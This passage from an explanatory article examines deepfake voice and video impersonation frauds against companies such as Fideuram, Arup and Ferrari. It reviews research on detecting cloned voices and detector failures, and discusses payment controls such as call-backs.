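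Still, listeners can give a cloned voice a low trustworthiness rating without recognizing it as fake, because a friend who sounds slightly less trustworthy than usual might have a cold or be calling from an airport.

Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, cloned the voices of people whom listeners knew less closely. Seventeen students heard a clone of their own lecturer, and 65 members of online communities heard a clone of a content creator they followed. Many of the online listeners commented that they recognised the voice, often adding that it differed from the original. This is only weak evidence that people would catch an impostor on the phone, because the study did not measure how often listeners spot a clone. It tested whether a familiar voice makes a character seem to share its owner's personality,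 and found that it mostly didn't. The voices also came from an animated character, whose stiff face drew many of the complaints, and were made with cloning tools released in 2023 and 2024.

Only one of these experiments used actual phone calls. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025), in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair lent a voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers describe the combination as "highly persuasive". Their sample of 14 participants was too small to estimate a success rate, and because they tested the voice and the number together, the study doesn't show which was more persuasive. The only defence participants could think of was a codeword agreed in advance between friends or family.

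None of this shows how often people detect a clone of a voice they know personally. For Molesini, much would depend on how well he knew Nastasi, and the press accounts don't report how often they spoke. Someone who talks to a lawyer a few times a year may recognise the voice without noticing that its rhythm is a little off.

### A listening test and a business call

Barrington and colleagues warn that their listeners gave the voices their full attention, and that people on real calls may be easier to fool. Listeners asked to label clips as real or AI-generated also knew that some were fake, and half of them were. A banker answering the phone expects almost none of his callers to be synthetic. The WhatsApp message had also told Molesini about a deal, so he might have been expecting a lawyer to call about it.

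Molesini believed that his group could lose an important operation if he delayed, and questioning the caller would have meant suggesting that a lawyer he knew might be an impostor. Paid volunteers in listening tests don't face this pressure, because they lose nothing by giving a wrong answer, and it would be hard to design an ethical test that reproduced it.

A real call should be easier to judge than a five-second clip in one respect, because it is longer and the listener can ask questions. Barrington's listeners were better at telling real from synthetic voices when clips were longer and when the speech was spontaneous. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. The follow-up couldn't separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity, but the researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller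 talking and asking open-ended questions.

This advice may work less well against live voice conversion. Barrington's clones were generated from text, including transcripts of the original speakers' spontaneous answers. In live conversion, a person supplies the hesitations and emphasis, so the conversation may sound natural for as long as the fraudster can keep it up. Open-ended questions are still worth asking, mainly because the impostor may not know the answers.

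Molesini's chance of catching the false Nastasi was probably lower than the 61% score for spotting clones, because nothing had prompted him to wonder whether the voice was fake.

### Automatic detectors

Software can also check for cloned voices. A detector is trained on examples of real and synthetic speech and gives each new clip a score. Researchers often report its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake clips it misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. A perfect detector would have a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

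Detectors do very well on laboratory recordings and much worse on recordings from outside the lab. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) found that error rates rose by 200 to 1,000 percent when they tested detectors on real deepfakes instead of a standard laboratory set. Adding more laboratory recordings to the training data did not help.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer fakes, using 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that social media users and visitors to a fact-checking site had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Three openly available detectors that had scored 0.99 or 1.00 on laboratory audio scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on this material.

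Training on part of the new collection raised the accuracy of the best of the three to 86%. The best commercial detector, in its December 2024 version, reached 89%, but that figure is probably too high because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels used in the test. When Chandra's team could not trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The detectors trained on the new material were also about 7% less accurate on languages other than English, which matters for a call between two Italians.

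Detectors often rely on the wrong cues. In the tests in *AUDDT* (2025), a detector performed close to chance on one collection of everyday recordings. It also flagged 82% of real speech as fake after enhancement software had cleaned up the sound. It had apparently learned to recognise the traces that neural networks leave in audio, whether or not the speaker was real. Many phones and meeting apps now routinely clean up speech with neural networks, so such a detector could flag many honest callers as fake.

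False alarms would soon make a detector useless to a busy executive. If it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine calls, an executive who took 20 calls a day would get about two false warnings daily, and would probably stop reading them long before an impostor called.

Phone lines make detection harder still. In *SONAR* (2025), one detector's error rate rose from about 6% to about 50% as the researchers cut the audio's sample rate from 16,000 measurements per second to 4,000. The lowest rate is worse than a normal call, since even old-fashioned phone lines use 8,000. Retraining the detector on audio with the same limits restored most of its accuracy.

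Compression alone can also make detection less accurate. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one detector made errors on 8% of real-world clips in their original form and on 25% after the strongest of four levels of ordinary compression. The lightest level did not increase errors. On laboratory clips, the strongest level raised the error rate from 0.3% to 8%.

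Some differences between real and synthetic speech survive a phone call. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compares 36 acoustic features and finds four that still separate the two strongly. All four describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract, which lies largely within the frequency range that phones transmit. A detector that used only those four kept nearly the same error rate across seven kinds of transmission, while one that used all 36 became erratic on narrowband calls. A steady error rate isn't necessarily low, but these features could plausibly be used to build detectors that work on phone calls.

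Better measurements may come soon. Podonos, which runs an independent ranking of detectors, has released versions of its 4,524 test clips that simulate landline, mobile and internet calls. As of November 2026, it had published no results for them. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the main test collections contain no speech from the newest generators. Most detectors are also designed for complete recordings, and researchers have done little work on live audio.

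WhatsApp's encryption adds a practical obstacle, because a detector would have to run on the executive's own phone.

Another limit of detectors, also relevant to Fideuram, is that a highly skilled human impersonator can be impossible to tell from an AI voice. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and relied on commercial detectors for some of their labels because of it. It is also uncertain whether the two best-known early voice frauds used AI or human impersonators.

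### The early cases of 2019 and 2020

*Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases of voice cloning by phone. In 2019, the chief executive of a UK energy firm took a call in what seemed to be his manager's voice and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. In 2020, a caller who sounded like a company director asked a Hong Kong bank manager, who had spoken to the director before, to authorise transfers totalling $35 million.

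Accounts differ on how much the Hong Kong victim sent. Mai's team writes that he transferred $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. The more common account, which goes back to a US court filing, is that he sent about $35 million. The $400,000 may have been only the portion that reached accounts in the United States, which American authorities could help to trace. For now, it is safer to describe $35 million as the amount the fraudsters asked for than as the amount they received.

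Mai's team treats voice cloning as a fact in both cases but mentions no recording, laboratory test or seized software. The energy firm's story became public through its insurer, which was not on the call. A court filing that asks for help with an investigation is more formal, but it sets out what investigators believe, not what a court has found. There is good evidence in both cases that the victim heard a voice he thought he knew, but it is an inference that a computer produced the voice, as it is for Fideuram.

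The inference is weaker for the early cases, because cloning was harder then. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* dates the dramatic improvement in cloning from short samples to 2023, and describes that year's cheap commercial services as striking. In 2019, a fraudster imitating a particular manager might have done better to hire a mimic. By February 2026, subscriptions to cloning services were inexpensive.

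The 2020 case is the closer precedent for Fideuram, because emails from a lawyer reportedly backed up the director's call. Both frauds used a senior executive's authority and a lawyer's involvement to make the deal look legitimate. In the Hong Kong case the executive phoned and the lawyer wrote, but in most accounts of Fideuram these roles were reversed. The fraudsters may have done this deliberately, because Molesini worked in Messina's group and had probably heard Messina speak more often than he had heard Nastasi. A written message meant they didn't have to imitate the voice he could judge better.

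## Faked video meetings

As far as has been reported, the Fideuram fraudsters never appeared to Molesini on video. Other gangs have faked entire video meetings, and in the best-known case the meeting convinced an employee who had doubted a written message.

### The Arup meeting

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London engineering and design firm, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* dates the first contact to mid-January. The employee received a message about a secret transaction, and the message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, looked like phishing.

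The sender invited him to a group video call to discuss the transaction. The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* describes an "encrypted" meeting with four to six other participants, including people he recognised from the finance department at headquarters. He was the only real person there, and after he briefly introduced himself, the fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, then ended it abruptly.

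Further instructions came through a messaging app. The employee made 15 transfers, averaging about HK$13 million each, to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only when he contacted head office. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, says a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiry. The Standard's account suggests closer to two weeks, which fits better with a message in mid-January and a police report on 29 January.

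Police announced the case on 4 February without naming the company. Arup's name came out in May, when a spokesperson told Prakash that the fraudsters had used "fake voices and images" and had not compromised any of the firm's internal systems. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum interview *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025).

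### Why the employee believed it

Police think the fraudsters recorded the meeting in advance. Hong Kong's security secretary said in a written reply to legislators in June 2024, the Government's *LCQ9*, that they had made the recording from public video clips and recordings of the finance chief's voice, so the employee never interacted with anyone. His short introduction of himself doesn't contradict this, because a recording can leave a pause for it.

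Baron Chan, the police superintendent who presented the case, said the fake colleagues were based on genuine online conferences. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos and used AI to add false voices. If so, much of what the employee saw may have been real footage of his colleagues, which would explain why they looked right. But this was only Chan's belief, and none of these accounts mentions a surviving recording of the meeting.

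Chan said the employee made the transfers because the people in the meeting looked like his real colleagues. The original message had come from a single sender whom he had reason to doubt, but in the meeting he saw several colleagues taking the transaction seriously. He could naturally have assumed that at least one of them would object if something was wrong. The same gang had faked all of them, so their apparent agreement was no better evidence than the original message.

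Impersonating a superior also helped the fraudsters. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector, told The Standard in *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that employees tend not to interrupt their superiors. The fraudsters claimed to be very busy and left as soon as they had given their instructions. This was believable behaviour for a finance chief, and it hid the fact that the recording couldn't answer questions.

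The fraudsters also contacted other Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. Police said the group meeting was pre-recorded, but it isn't clear whether the one-to-one calls included any real conversation.

### Two meetings in Singapore

On 24 March 2025, a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), the sender told him to join a video conference two days later about restructuring the regional business, and to deal with a partner at a law firm. The supposed lawyer phoned to stress that the project was important and confidential, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement.

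The next day the fraudsters moved the meeting up to that day, which left him less time to mention it to anyone. On Zoom he saw deepfakes of the chief executive and others. The meeting and the lawyer's later messages persuaded him to send more than $499,000 from the company's account on 26 March. He became suspicious a day later, when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, and alerted his bank quickly enough for police to secure the money.

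Less than two weeks before the first message, the Singapore Police Force had warned the public about such scams in its *Joint advisory on scams involving digital manipulation* (2025), which included an annex on the signs of manipulated audio and video. The case report doesn't record whether the director had seen it.

Singapore also has the best-documented case of 2026, because police obtained footage of the meeting. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the secretary to the cabinet. It invited him to a meeting with Lawrence Wong, the prime minister. An email from a Proton address, rather than a government one, asked for urgent funding related to the situation in the Strait of Hormuz and included a forged letter of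 guarantee promising that the government would repay him within 15 business days. Massimo Moratti had expected a similar refund from the Bank of Italy when he paid the Crosetto impersonator.

Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists Singapore's president and prime minister, Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates and representatives of the investment firm BlackRock among those impersonated. Someone introduced the victim as one of the private-sector participants. The fake officials gave a briefing on the strait, and the fake prime minister closed by acknowledging the victim's attendance.

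That acknowledgement must have felt like proof that the prime minister could see him. But the fraudsters knew who was coming, so they could have recorded it beforehand. After the meeting, an impostor posing as a lawyer persuaded him to pay, and he sent at least 4.9 million Singapore dollars in several transfers. He later felt that something was wrong and contacted the real cabinet secretary, who had not invited him to any meeting.

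The fraud succeeded despite several faults that police found in the footage. The speakers' lips didn't match their words, and all the speech came from one Zoom account, whoever appeared to be talking. The background was distorted and partly covered the Zoom logo. Police concluded that the fraudsters had laid false speech over pre-recorded video.

### The call from the false Kuleba

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, spoke with a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister and whom Cardin had met before. Cardin's office had received an email that seemed to come from Kuleba. Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*, which broke the story, says the conversation took place on Zoom.

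The caller looked and sounded as Kuleba had in the past, according to a notice from the Senate's security office. His questions gave him away. SecurityWeek's *Sophistication of AI-Backed Operation Targeting Senator Points to Future of Deepfake Schemes*, which quotes the notice, reports that he asked Cardin, "Do you support long range missiles into Russian territory?" and insisted on an answer. He also asked politically charged questions about the coming US election, probably to bait Cardin into commenting on a candidate. Cardin and his staff became suspicious, ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

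Cardin had met the real man, so he could judge whether a former diplomat would talk like that. People briefed on the investigation told Punchbowl News that the Russian government might have been behind the call, which could have produced useful propaganda. This purpose made the impostor easier to catch, because he had to push Cardin to say something quotable. A fraudster who only wants a payment can stay close to what the real person would say.

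The notice credits the fake with "technical sophistication and believability", but these accounts include no forensic analysis of it. The sources thought AI had probably recreated the voice. The questions and answers are good evidence that someone was speaking live, and the obvious way to fake the video would be to replace the speaker's face with Kuleba's.

### Recorded and live fakes

Fraudsters who record a fake in advance have time to start from real footage, generate new speech, alter the mouth to match and discard any take that looks wrong. The recording can't react to anything unexpected, so they have to arrange a meeting in which the victim mostly listens.

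In a live fake, an impostor faces a camera while software replaces his face in each frame with the target's, keeping his expression and the angle of his head. The meeting software receives the altered video as if it came from an ordinary webcam. At 25 frames a second, the face-swapping software has about 40 milliseconds for each frame, and nobody can go back to correct a bad one. If the impostor also needs the target's voice, a second program has to convert his speech at the same time and keep it synchronized with his lips.

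Rachel Tobac, a security specialist, told SecurityWeek after the Cardin call in 2024 that combining live video and live audio fakes had become simpler in the previous few months. After the Arup fraud, Greig tried to make a live deepfake of himself using free software. It took him about 45 minutes, and he said the result "wasn't particularly convincing". He had technical experience but was new to deepfakes and worked alone, so his attempt is a better guide to how little effort a crude fake takes than to what a well-prepared gang can do.

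### Turning the head and covering the face

Much of the advice from 2024 relies on the weaknesses of live face replacement. Hong Kong's security secretary suggested asking the other person to turn their head up, down, left and right. Prakash also suggested asking them to change the light or pick up a pencil, and Tyler Chan suggested asking them to cover part of their face.

These tests target weaknesses in face-replacement software. The software works best on a frontal view, where both eyes, the nose and the mouth are visible. A profile has fewer landmarks to track, and the software has often been trained on fewer pictures of the target at that angle. When a hand passes in front of the face, the software has to determine which parts of the picture to replace, and a weaker system may smear the fingers or draw the face over them.

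There is little published evidence on how often the tests catch a live fake made with the software of 2025 or 2026. Most of it comes from fraud against banks, and it suggests that head turns are an unreliable test. Frank on Fraud's *He Used AI Agents To Wear Other People’s Faces And Steal Money* describes an Israeli case from 2026 in which, according to investigators, a man used leaked identity photos to make videos of strangers smiling, blinking and turning their heads. The videos fooled the banks that relied on them. The Hong Kong Government reported in June 2026 that a gang had put deepfaked portraits on lost identity cards and passed online banks' facial recognition.

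These cases show that software can produce a convincing head turn from very little material. They don't prove that live fakes can now do the same in conversation. A bank's check asks for a predictable movement, so a fraudster may be able to prepare the clip beforehand, whereas a colleague on a call can ask for anything at any moment and keep talking while the other person does it. Still, it would be optimistic to expect live systems to stay far behind.

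A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Suppose that turning the head exposes half of all live fakes and that real people always pass. Anyone who fails is then an impostor, but passing only halves the odds that someone is one, which is poor protection for a payment of several million euros. Covering the face may be harder for the software than turning the head, but these cases don't show whether it is.

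Almost any request can expose a recorded meeting, because the people on screen can't comply. The Arup employee could have asked the finance chief what they had discussed the previous week, but it would have been awkward to interrupt his boss in front of his colleagues. Even if he had asked, a fraudster could have blamed the connection, closed the meeting and carried on by text.

### Fideuram without video

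Fideuram transferred about $108 million without any reported video, more than four times what Arup sent.

The size of a loss depends heavily on how much money the victim can move and how soon somebody notices, so the larger sum in the Fideuram fraud does not show that video is useless to fraudsters. Molesini was the chairman of a bank and could order payments from its treasury, while the Arup victim worked in the finance department of one office. Losses after fake video meetings also vary enormously. In May 2024 a trading company's employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference of nearly 30 minutes with a fake finance chief from the UK, who told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million, a fiftieth of the Arup sum.

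Video isn't necessary for a large fraud, though. Ma reports in *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* that a senior director at another multinational sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the company's chief executive, and mentions neither video nor AI. The sum is two-thirds of the Arup loss. To find out how much video improves a fraudster's chances, researchers would need to know how many attempts failed with and without it, but companies rarely publicise the attempts they catch.

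Video probably helps fraudsters most when the victim has doubts that a message or call can't settle, as at Arup. It can also show a group of people apparently agreeing, which is hard to do by phone. The Fideuram fraudsters got a similar effect by posing as a chief executive in writing, a lawyer by phone and a law firm by email. Molesini seems to have been convinced without a video call, which would have given him another chance to notice a mistake by comparing a moving face with his memory of Messina or Nastasi.

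An American prosecution also suggests that fraudsters treat video as optional. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against three men over frauds totalling $129 million (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, a wording that follows an order from President Trump, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars. The men allegedly imitated executives' "voices and/or images", according to Woollacott's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (2026). These accounts report neither a denial nor an admission from the men, and no court has tested the allegations.

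The alleged method resembles the one used on Molesini. The gang impersonated a chief executive to ask an employee for help with a confidential transaction, then sent the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm, whom it also impersonated. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop victims from talking to their colleagues. None of the coverage connects the three men with the Fideuram fraud, and none of the men is 48, the age the Italian press gives for the suspect in that case.

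Fake lawyers also took part in both Singapore cases. Unlike a recorded meeting, they could answer the victim's questions, ask for secrecy and give payment instructions by phone or text.

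## How a senior order passes a company's checks, and what has stopped it

Fraudsters who have convinced one executive still need to get the company to release the money, and most large companies have several people handle a request before paying it. Those people did not stop the fraud at Fideuram, but a manager at Ferrari stopped a very similar one by asking a single question.

### From request to release

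A large payment usually starts when someone requests it and gives a reason. A finance employee enters the amount and account details, one or more managers approve the payment, and the treasury releases it to the banking system. During this process, someone should also check the beneficiary, the person or company receiving the money. This is quick for a regular supplier, whose account details are already on file, but for a new beneficiary the company needs evidence that the recipient exists, owns the account and is owed the money.

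Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before sending an ordinary euro transfer, and to warn the payer if it doesn't. This catches a fraudster who gives a real supplier's name with his own account number, but not one who opens an account for a shell company and gives that company's true name.

Dual authorisation requires two people to approve a payment. It works well against a dishonest employee, who would need an accomplice, and against typing errors, which both people would have to miss. Its value depends on the two people deciding independently.

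A careful approver establishes who gave the order and whether the company has a good reason to pay. When the order comes from the chairman, people tend to stop once they are sure it was him. He outranks them, he knows about deals they have never heard of, and he may have a legitimate reason for not explaining. Asking to see the contract will delay the payment and may annoy him. It helps only if the order is fraudulent, and most approvers will never receive a fraudulent one. So the second approver signs because the chairman wants the payment, without independently judging whether the company should make it.

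In a call-back, someone contacts the supposed sender at a number or address already on file and asks whether the request is real, so the check doesn't rely on rank. The call has to go to the person who supposedly gave the original order. If a Fideuram employee had phoned Molesini to check, he would have sincerely confirmed the payments. Only Messina could have said he had never asked for them.

Italy's national police, the Polizia di Stato, say fraudsters who impersonate executives usually research the company online and look through the social media accounts of its managers and staff to learn how they work together. In one case the police describe, someone at a company in an industrial group thought he was dealing with the group's chief executive and sent more than €1 million abroad. Officers blocked the transfer and returned the money.

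### Fideuram's approvals

Most press accounts of Fideuram's approvals mention only the chairman's order to the finance director. The fullest account is Williams (2026), *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, which follows the Milan court's seizure decree. The article reads like a rough translation from Italian, so its exact wording may be unreliable. But La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same dates for the fraud, 23 to 25 February, and the article's other details are specific enough to suggest that they came from the decree.

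In this version, the message to Molesini came from a number other than the one he had for Messina, but the sender's familiar tone and the things he mentioned persuaded Molesini. The false Messina said that an urgent takeover of an international bank had to stay secret and go through Fideuram to prevent leaks. Il Giornale instead reports that the excuse was a technical obstacle, and mentions no demand for secrecy. The fraudsters may have used both excuses.

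The false Nastasi then asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement. The impostor sent a power of attorney that appeared to be signed by Intesa's top management, followed by eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

Williams's account differs most from the others on Fideuram's head of finance and treasury. In the others, he never dealt with the fraudsters, but Williams writes that the finance head got a fake WhatsApp message of his own from someone posing as the company's chief executive (apparently Fideuram's, though the wording is imprecise). The sender told him that Molesini would contact him about urgent and confidential transfers, and Molesini then did.

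The head of finance had a forged message and a sincere order from the chairman, who had been deceived. The message explained why the chairman was suddenly ordering payments, and the order made the message seem real, so the head of finance could reasonably have thought that the two most senior people in the bank agreed. The fraudsters could predict the order because they had arranged it.

They may also have needed the extra message. Under the Bank of Italy's governance rules, a bank's chairman should not normally have an executive role, so an instruction to move treasury money would more naturally come from the chief executive. A finance chief who heard only from Molesini might have wondered why the chairman was giving the order.

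If this account is right, the head of finance had a better chance of stopping the fraud than the first reports suggested. He could have called his own chief executive about the message without challenging his chairman's reasons, which would have been fairly natural before sending tens of millions of euros. The chief executive would presumably have known nothing about it.

The bank also had time to reconsider, because the payments were spread over three days. The first, for €4.98 million, left on 23 February, the day Molesini received the first message. Six more followed the next day, averaging about €7.9 million, and four on 25 February, averaging about €10.6 million. These dates are hard to reconcile with Forbes Italia's statement that all the money left within a few hours. The amounts may have risen because the fraudsters wanted to see a smaller payment succeed before asking for larger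 ones. The first payment might also have been kept just under €5 million because of an approval limit at that level, but none of these accounts mentions one, and the later payments would have exceeded it.

The takeover story itself deserved some checking. Molesini and his finance chief, who both worked in banking, would have known that a buyer generally needs regulators' permission to take over a bank and that getting it takes months. Someone could also have asked why the money was going to a string of Portuguese companies. The fraudsters may have had an answer, such as deposits or advisers' fees, but secrecy would have hidden the deal from the lawyers and compliance staff who were most likely to ask.

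It is not clear who raised the alarm. Il Giornale and Reuters credit Fideuram itself. Williams reports that Banco BPI, the Portuguese bank that had received the first transfer, told Fideuram on 25 February that the transactions looked suspicious, and that Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. Both accounts can be true if the Portuguese warning came first. In that case, the people who stopped the fraud worked for another bank, had not been told about a secret takeover, and had no reason to defer to Molesini.

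Much of what an auditor would want to know remains unpublished. The accounts do not report:

- whether payments of this size needed a second approval, and who gave it
- whether Fideuram had a call-back rule that somebody waived
- whether Molesini had any formal power to order treasury payments
- what supporting documents the head of finance saw

Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether Fideuram lacked adequate controls or had them and let its chairman bypass them. The remedy depends on which is true. A bank can add a missing call-back rule, but if staff waive the rule for the chairman, the bank has to make it safe for them to refuse him.

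### The other two banks in Milan

Milan prosecutors are investigating two more frauds against banks, which il Giornale described without naming the victims. In the larger one, fraudsters allegedly deceived a manager into authorising about €24 million in transactions in May 2026. The bank was Banca Ifis, according to a Corriere della Sera headline carried in Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram le frodi digitali in crescita del 76%* (2026). For comparison, the same page lists a report that Ifis made a net profit of €8 million in the first half of 2026, down from €88 million a year earlier because of large accounting adjustments.

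The money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. Authorities blocked part of it in Barcelona under a seizure order. According to a summary on Zazoom's page, the judge Sara Cipolla issued the order. The prosecutor, Enrico Pavone, is not one of the three handling the Fideuram case.

The smaller fraud took about €2 million, some of which the authorities recovered in Croatia. La Stampa's headline names Ifis and a *banca di credito cooperativo*, a local cooperative bank, as the victims besides Fideuram. Ifis was the victim in the €24 million case, so the cooperative bank was presumably the victim in the €2 million one, which fits il Giornale's description of a smaller institution. These reports don't name the bank. Barbara Benzi, who is also working on the Fideuram case, is handling the €2 million case.

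Both banks reported the frauds themselves, and both investigations have suspects. In all three cases, the fraudsters reportedly used fake WhatsApp messages, emails that seemed to come from real people, and calls in cloned voices. Prosecutors have not connected the investigations, and the similarity doesn't prove that one gang was responsible, because this method is widely known.

Nothing published shows whether a second person had to approve the payments at Ifis. The manager authorised them about three months after the Fideuram fraud and four months before the public learned of it. Unless Italian banks had warned one another privately, staff at Ifis could not have known that fraudsters had used a very similar approach on the chairman of a much larger group's private bank.

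### Ferrari and WPP

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as Benedetto Vigna, the carmaker's chief executive. The number was unfamiliar, but the profile photo showed Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to expect a confidentiality agreement from a lawyer and asked for discretion. The executive then received a phone call in a good imitation of Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency-hedging transaction.

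The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the caller's intonation. When he said he needed to verify who was calling and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

Fraudsters tried nearly the same approach on Molesini 19 months later, including the unfamiliar number, the secret acquisition and the confidentiality agreement. The executive was suspicious of the voice, but the question let him settle the matter without trusting his ear or accusing anyone of sounding odd.

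No Ferrari rule required him to ask, as far as has been reported. He improvised a question about a book Vigna had recently recommended. The recommendation was lucky, but he could probably have found another question, since two people who work together nearly always have some recent private exchange to ask about. Unlike most victims, he told a man who sounded like his boss that he had to prove who he was. A company can't count on everyone to do that. If he hadn't thought of a question, he could have hung up and called Vigna's usual number.

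The attempt at WPP, the advertising group, is less instructive because the public account leaves out what stopped it. The Guardian reported in May 2024 that fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with a photo of Mark Read, then WPP's chief executive, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting. In the meeting, they used a voice clone and YouTube footage of another senior executive, and posed as Read off camera in the chat window. They asked the head of one of WPP's agencies to set up a new business, aiming to get money and personal details.

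WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, including the executive the fraudsters had approached. The executive may have called Read, noticed a flaw in the voice or found the request strange, so it is impossible to tell whether a rule or luck saved the company. The type of request may also have helped, because setting up a business takes more people and more time than a bank transfer, and any of those people might mention it to the real Read. Afterwards Read warned colleagues to be suspicious of requests for passports or money transfers, and of any secret acquisition.

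### What recognising a voice is worth

A simple calculation shows why a familiar voice used to be good evidence of a caller's identity and is now much weaker. Suppose 1% of urgent payment requests by phone are fraudulent, and an executive recognises a genuine caller's voice 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 come from impostors and 9,900 are genuine, and he recognises the voice in 9,405 of the genuine calls.

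Before voice cloning, an impostor might have sounded like the right person 2% of the time, so the executive would "recognise" two of the 100 impostors. Of the 9,407 calls in which he recognises the voice, two would be fraudulent, or about 0.02%. The risk that a call is fraudulent is therefore about a fiftieth of what it was before he recognised the voice.

Now suppose that a clone passes 80% of the time, close to the rate at which listeners in one experiment matched clones to the people they imitated. The executive recognises 80 of the 100 impostors, and the risk after recognition is

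$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0084$$

or about 0.84%, barely less than the 1% he started with. For a payment of €95 million, the expected loss (the risk multiplied by the amount) is €950,000 before he hears the voice. Afterwards it is about €20,000 with the old impostor and about €800,000 with the clone.

The 1% is an assumption, and surveys can't supply the real figure. Corriere, in the passage on Zazoom, cites a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, a body for corporate treasury and finance staff. The survey found that fraudsters had targeted executives at 74% of companies in 2025, up from 63% in 2024. Those percentages measure the share of companies targeted, not the share of requests that were false, so a company can be counted because of one false request among thousands of genuine ones.

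For the request Molesini received, a starting risk of 1% was almost certainly too low. A secret, urgent transfer abroad, requested from an unfamiliar number, might easily have an even chance of being fraudulent. Recognising the voice then lowers the risk from 50% to 2% if impostors rarely pass, but only to 46% if they pass 80% of the time.

Molesini also had a message and emails, so he could have felt he had three separate signs that the order was real. Suppose he thought each had a 10% chance of seeming right if it were fake, and a 95% chance if it were real. Treating them as independent, he would put the chance of three fakes all fooling him at one in a thousand. Starting again from a 1% risk of fraud, he would put the risk at about one in 85,000 after all three seemed right.

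But one gang prepared all three, and if it had studied Molesini well enough to write a convincing message, it had probably prepared the call and the emails equally well. In the extreme case, the call and the emails always fool him if the message does. The chance of all three passing is then still 10%, and the risk of fraud is about one in 850, a hundred times higher than he thought. The real risk would lie between his estimate and this one, since even a good gang can make mistakes on a call.

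A call-back differs because the fraudsters don't control who answers. However good the voice clone is, a call to Messina's usual number reaches Messina or his office. Suppose impostors still get past a call-back 1% of the time, perhaps because they changed the number on file or diverted the phone, and the real person confirms a genuine request 99% of the time. A call-back alone would then cut a 1% risk to about 0.01%, and a 50% risk to 1%. These rates are also invented, but a call-back greatly reduces the risk whenever taking over a phone number is much harder than imitating its owner.

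### AI or weak controls

Accounts of the Fideuram fraud differ, at least in emphasis, on how far AI was responsible. Even within one article, Il Giornale begins by saying that the fraudsters only had to exploit trust between senior people in one group, but ends by calling the cloned voice a step change from earlier Italian frauds, such as those that cost the betting company Sisal €5.5 million and the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million.

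The best argument that AI made a difference is that Molesini had a real warning sign, the unfamiliar number, and may have disregarded it because he knew the voice. Without a clone, the gang would have needed an Italian speaker who could imitate a particular Milan lawyer well enough to fool an acquaintance, and such people are rare. Software also lets fraudsters try the same thing on many targets. Forbes Italia makes a broader version of this argument, citing a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic said that AI has narrowed the gap between what a state and a lone criminal can do. Three banks reporting voice-clone frauds to the prosecutors of one city would fit this view.

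The banking union Fabi calculated from police data that the value of digital fraud in Italy rose from €152 million to €269 million, according to the Corriere passage on Zazoom. These figures cover every kind of digital fraud, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

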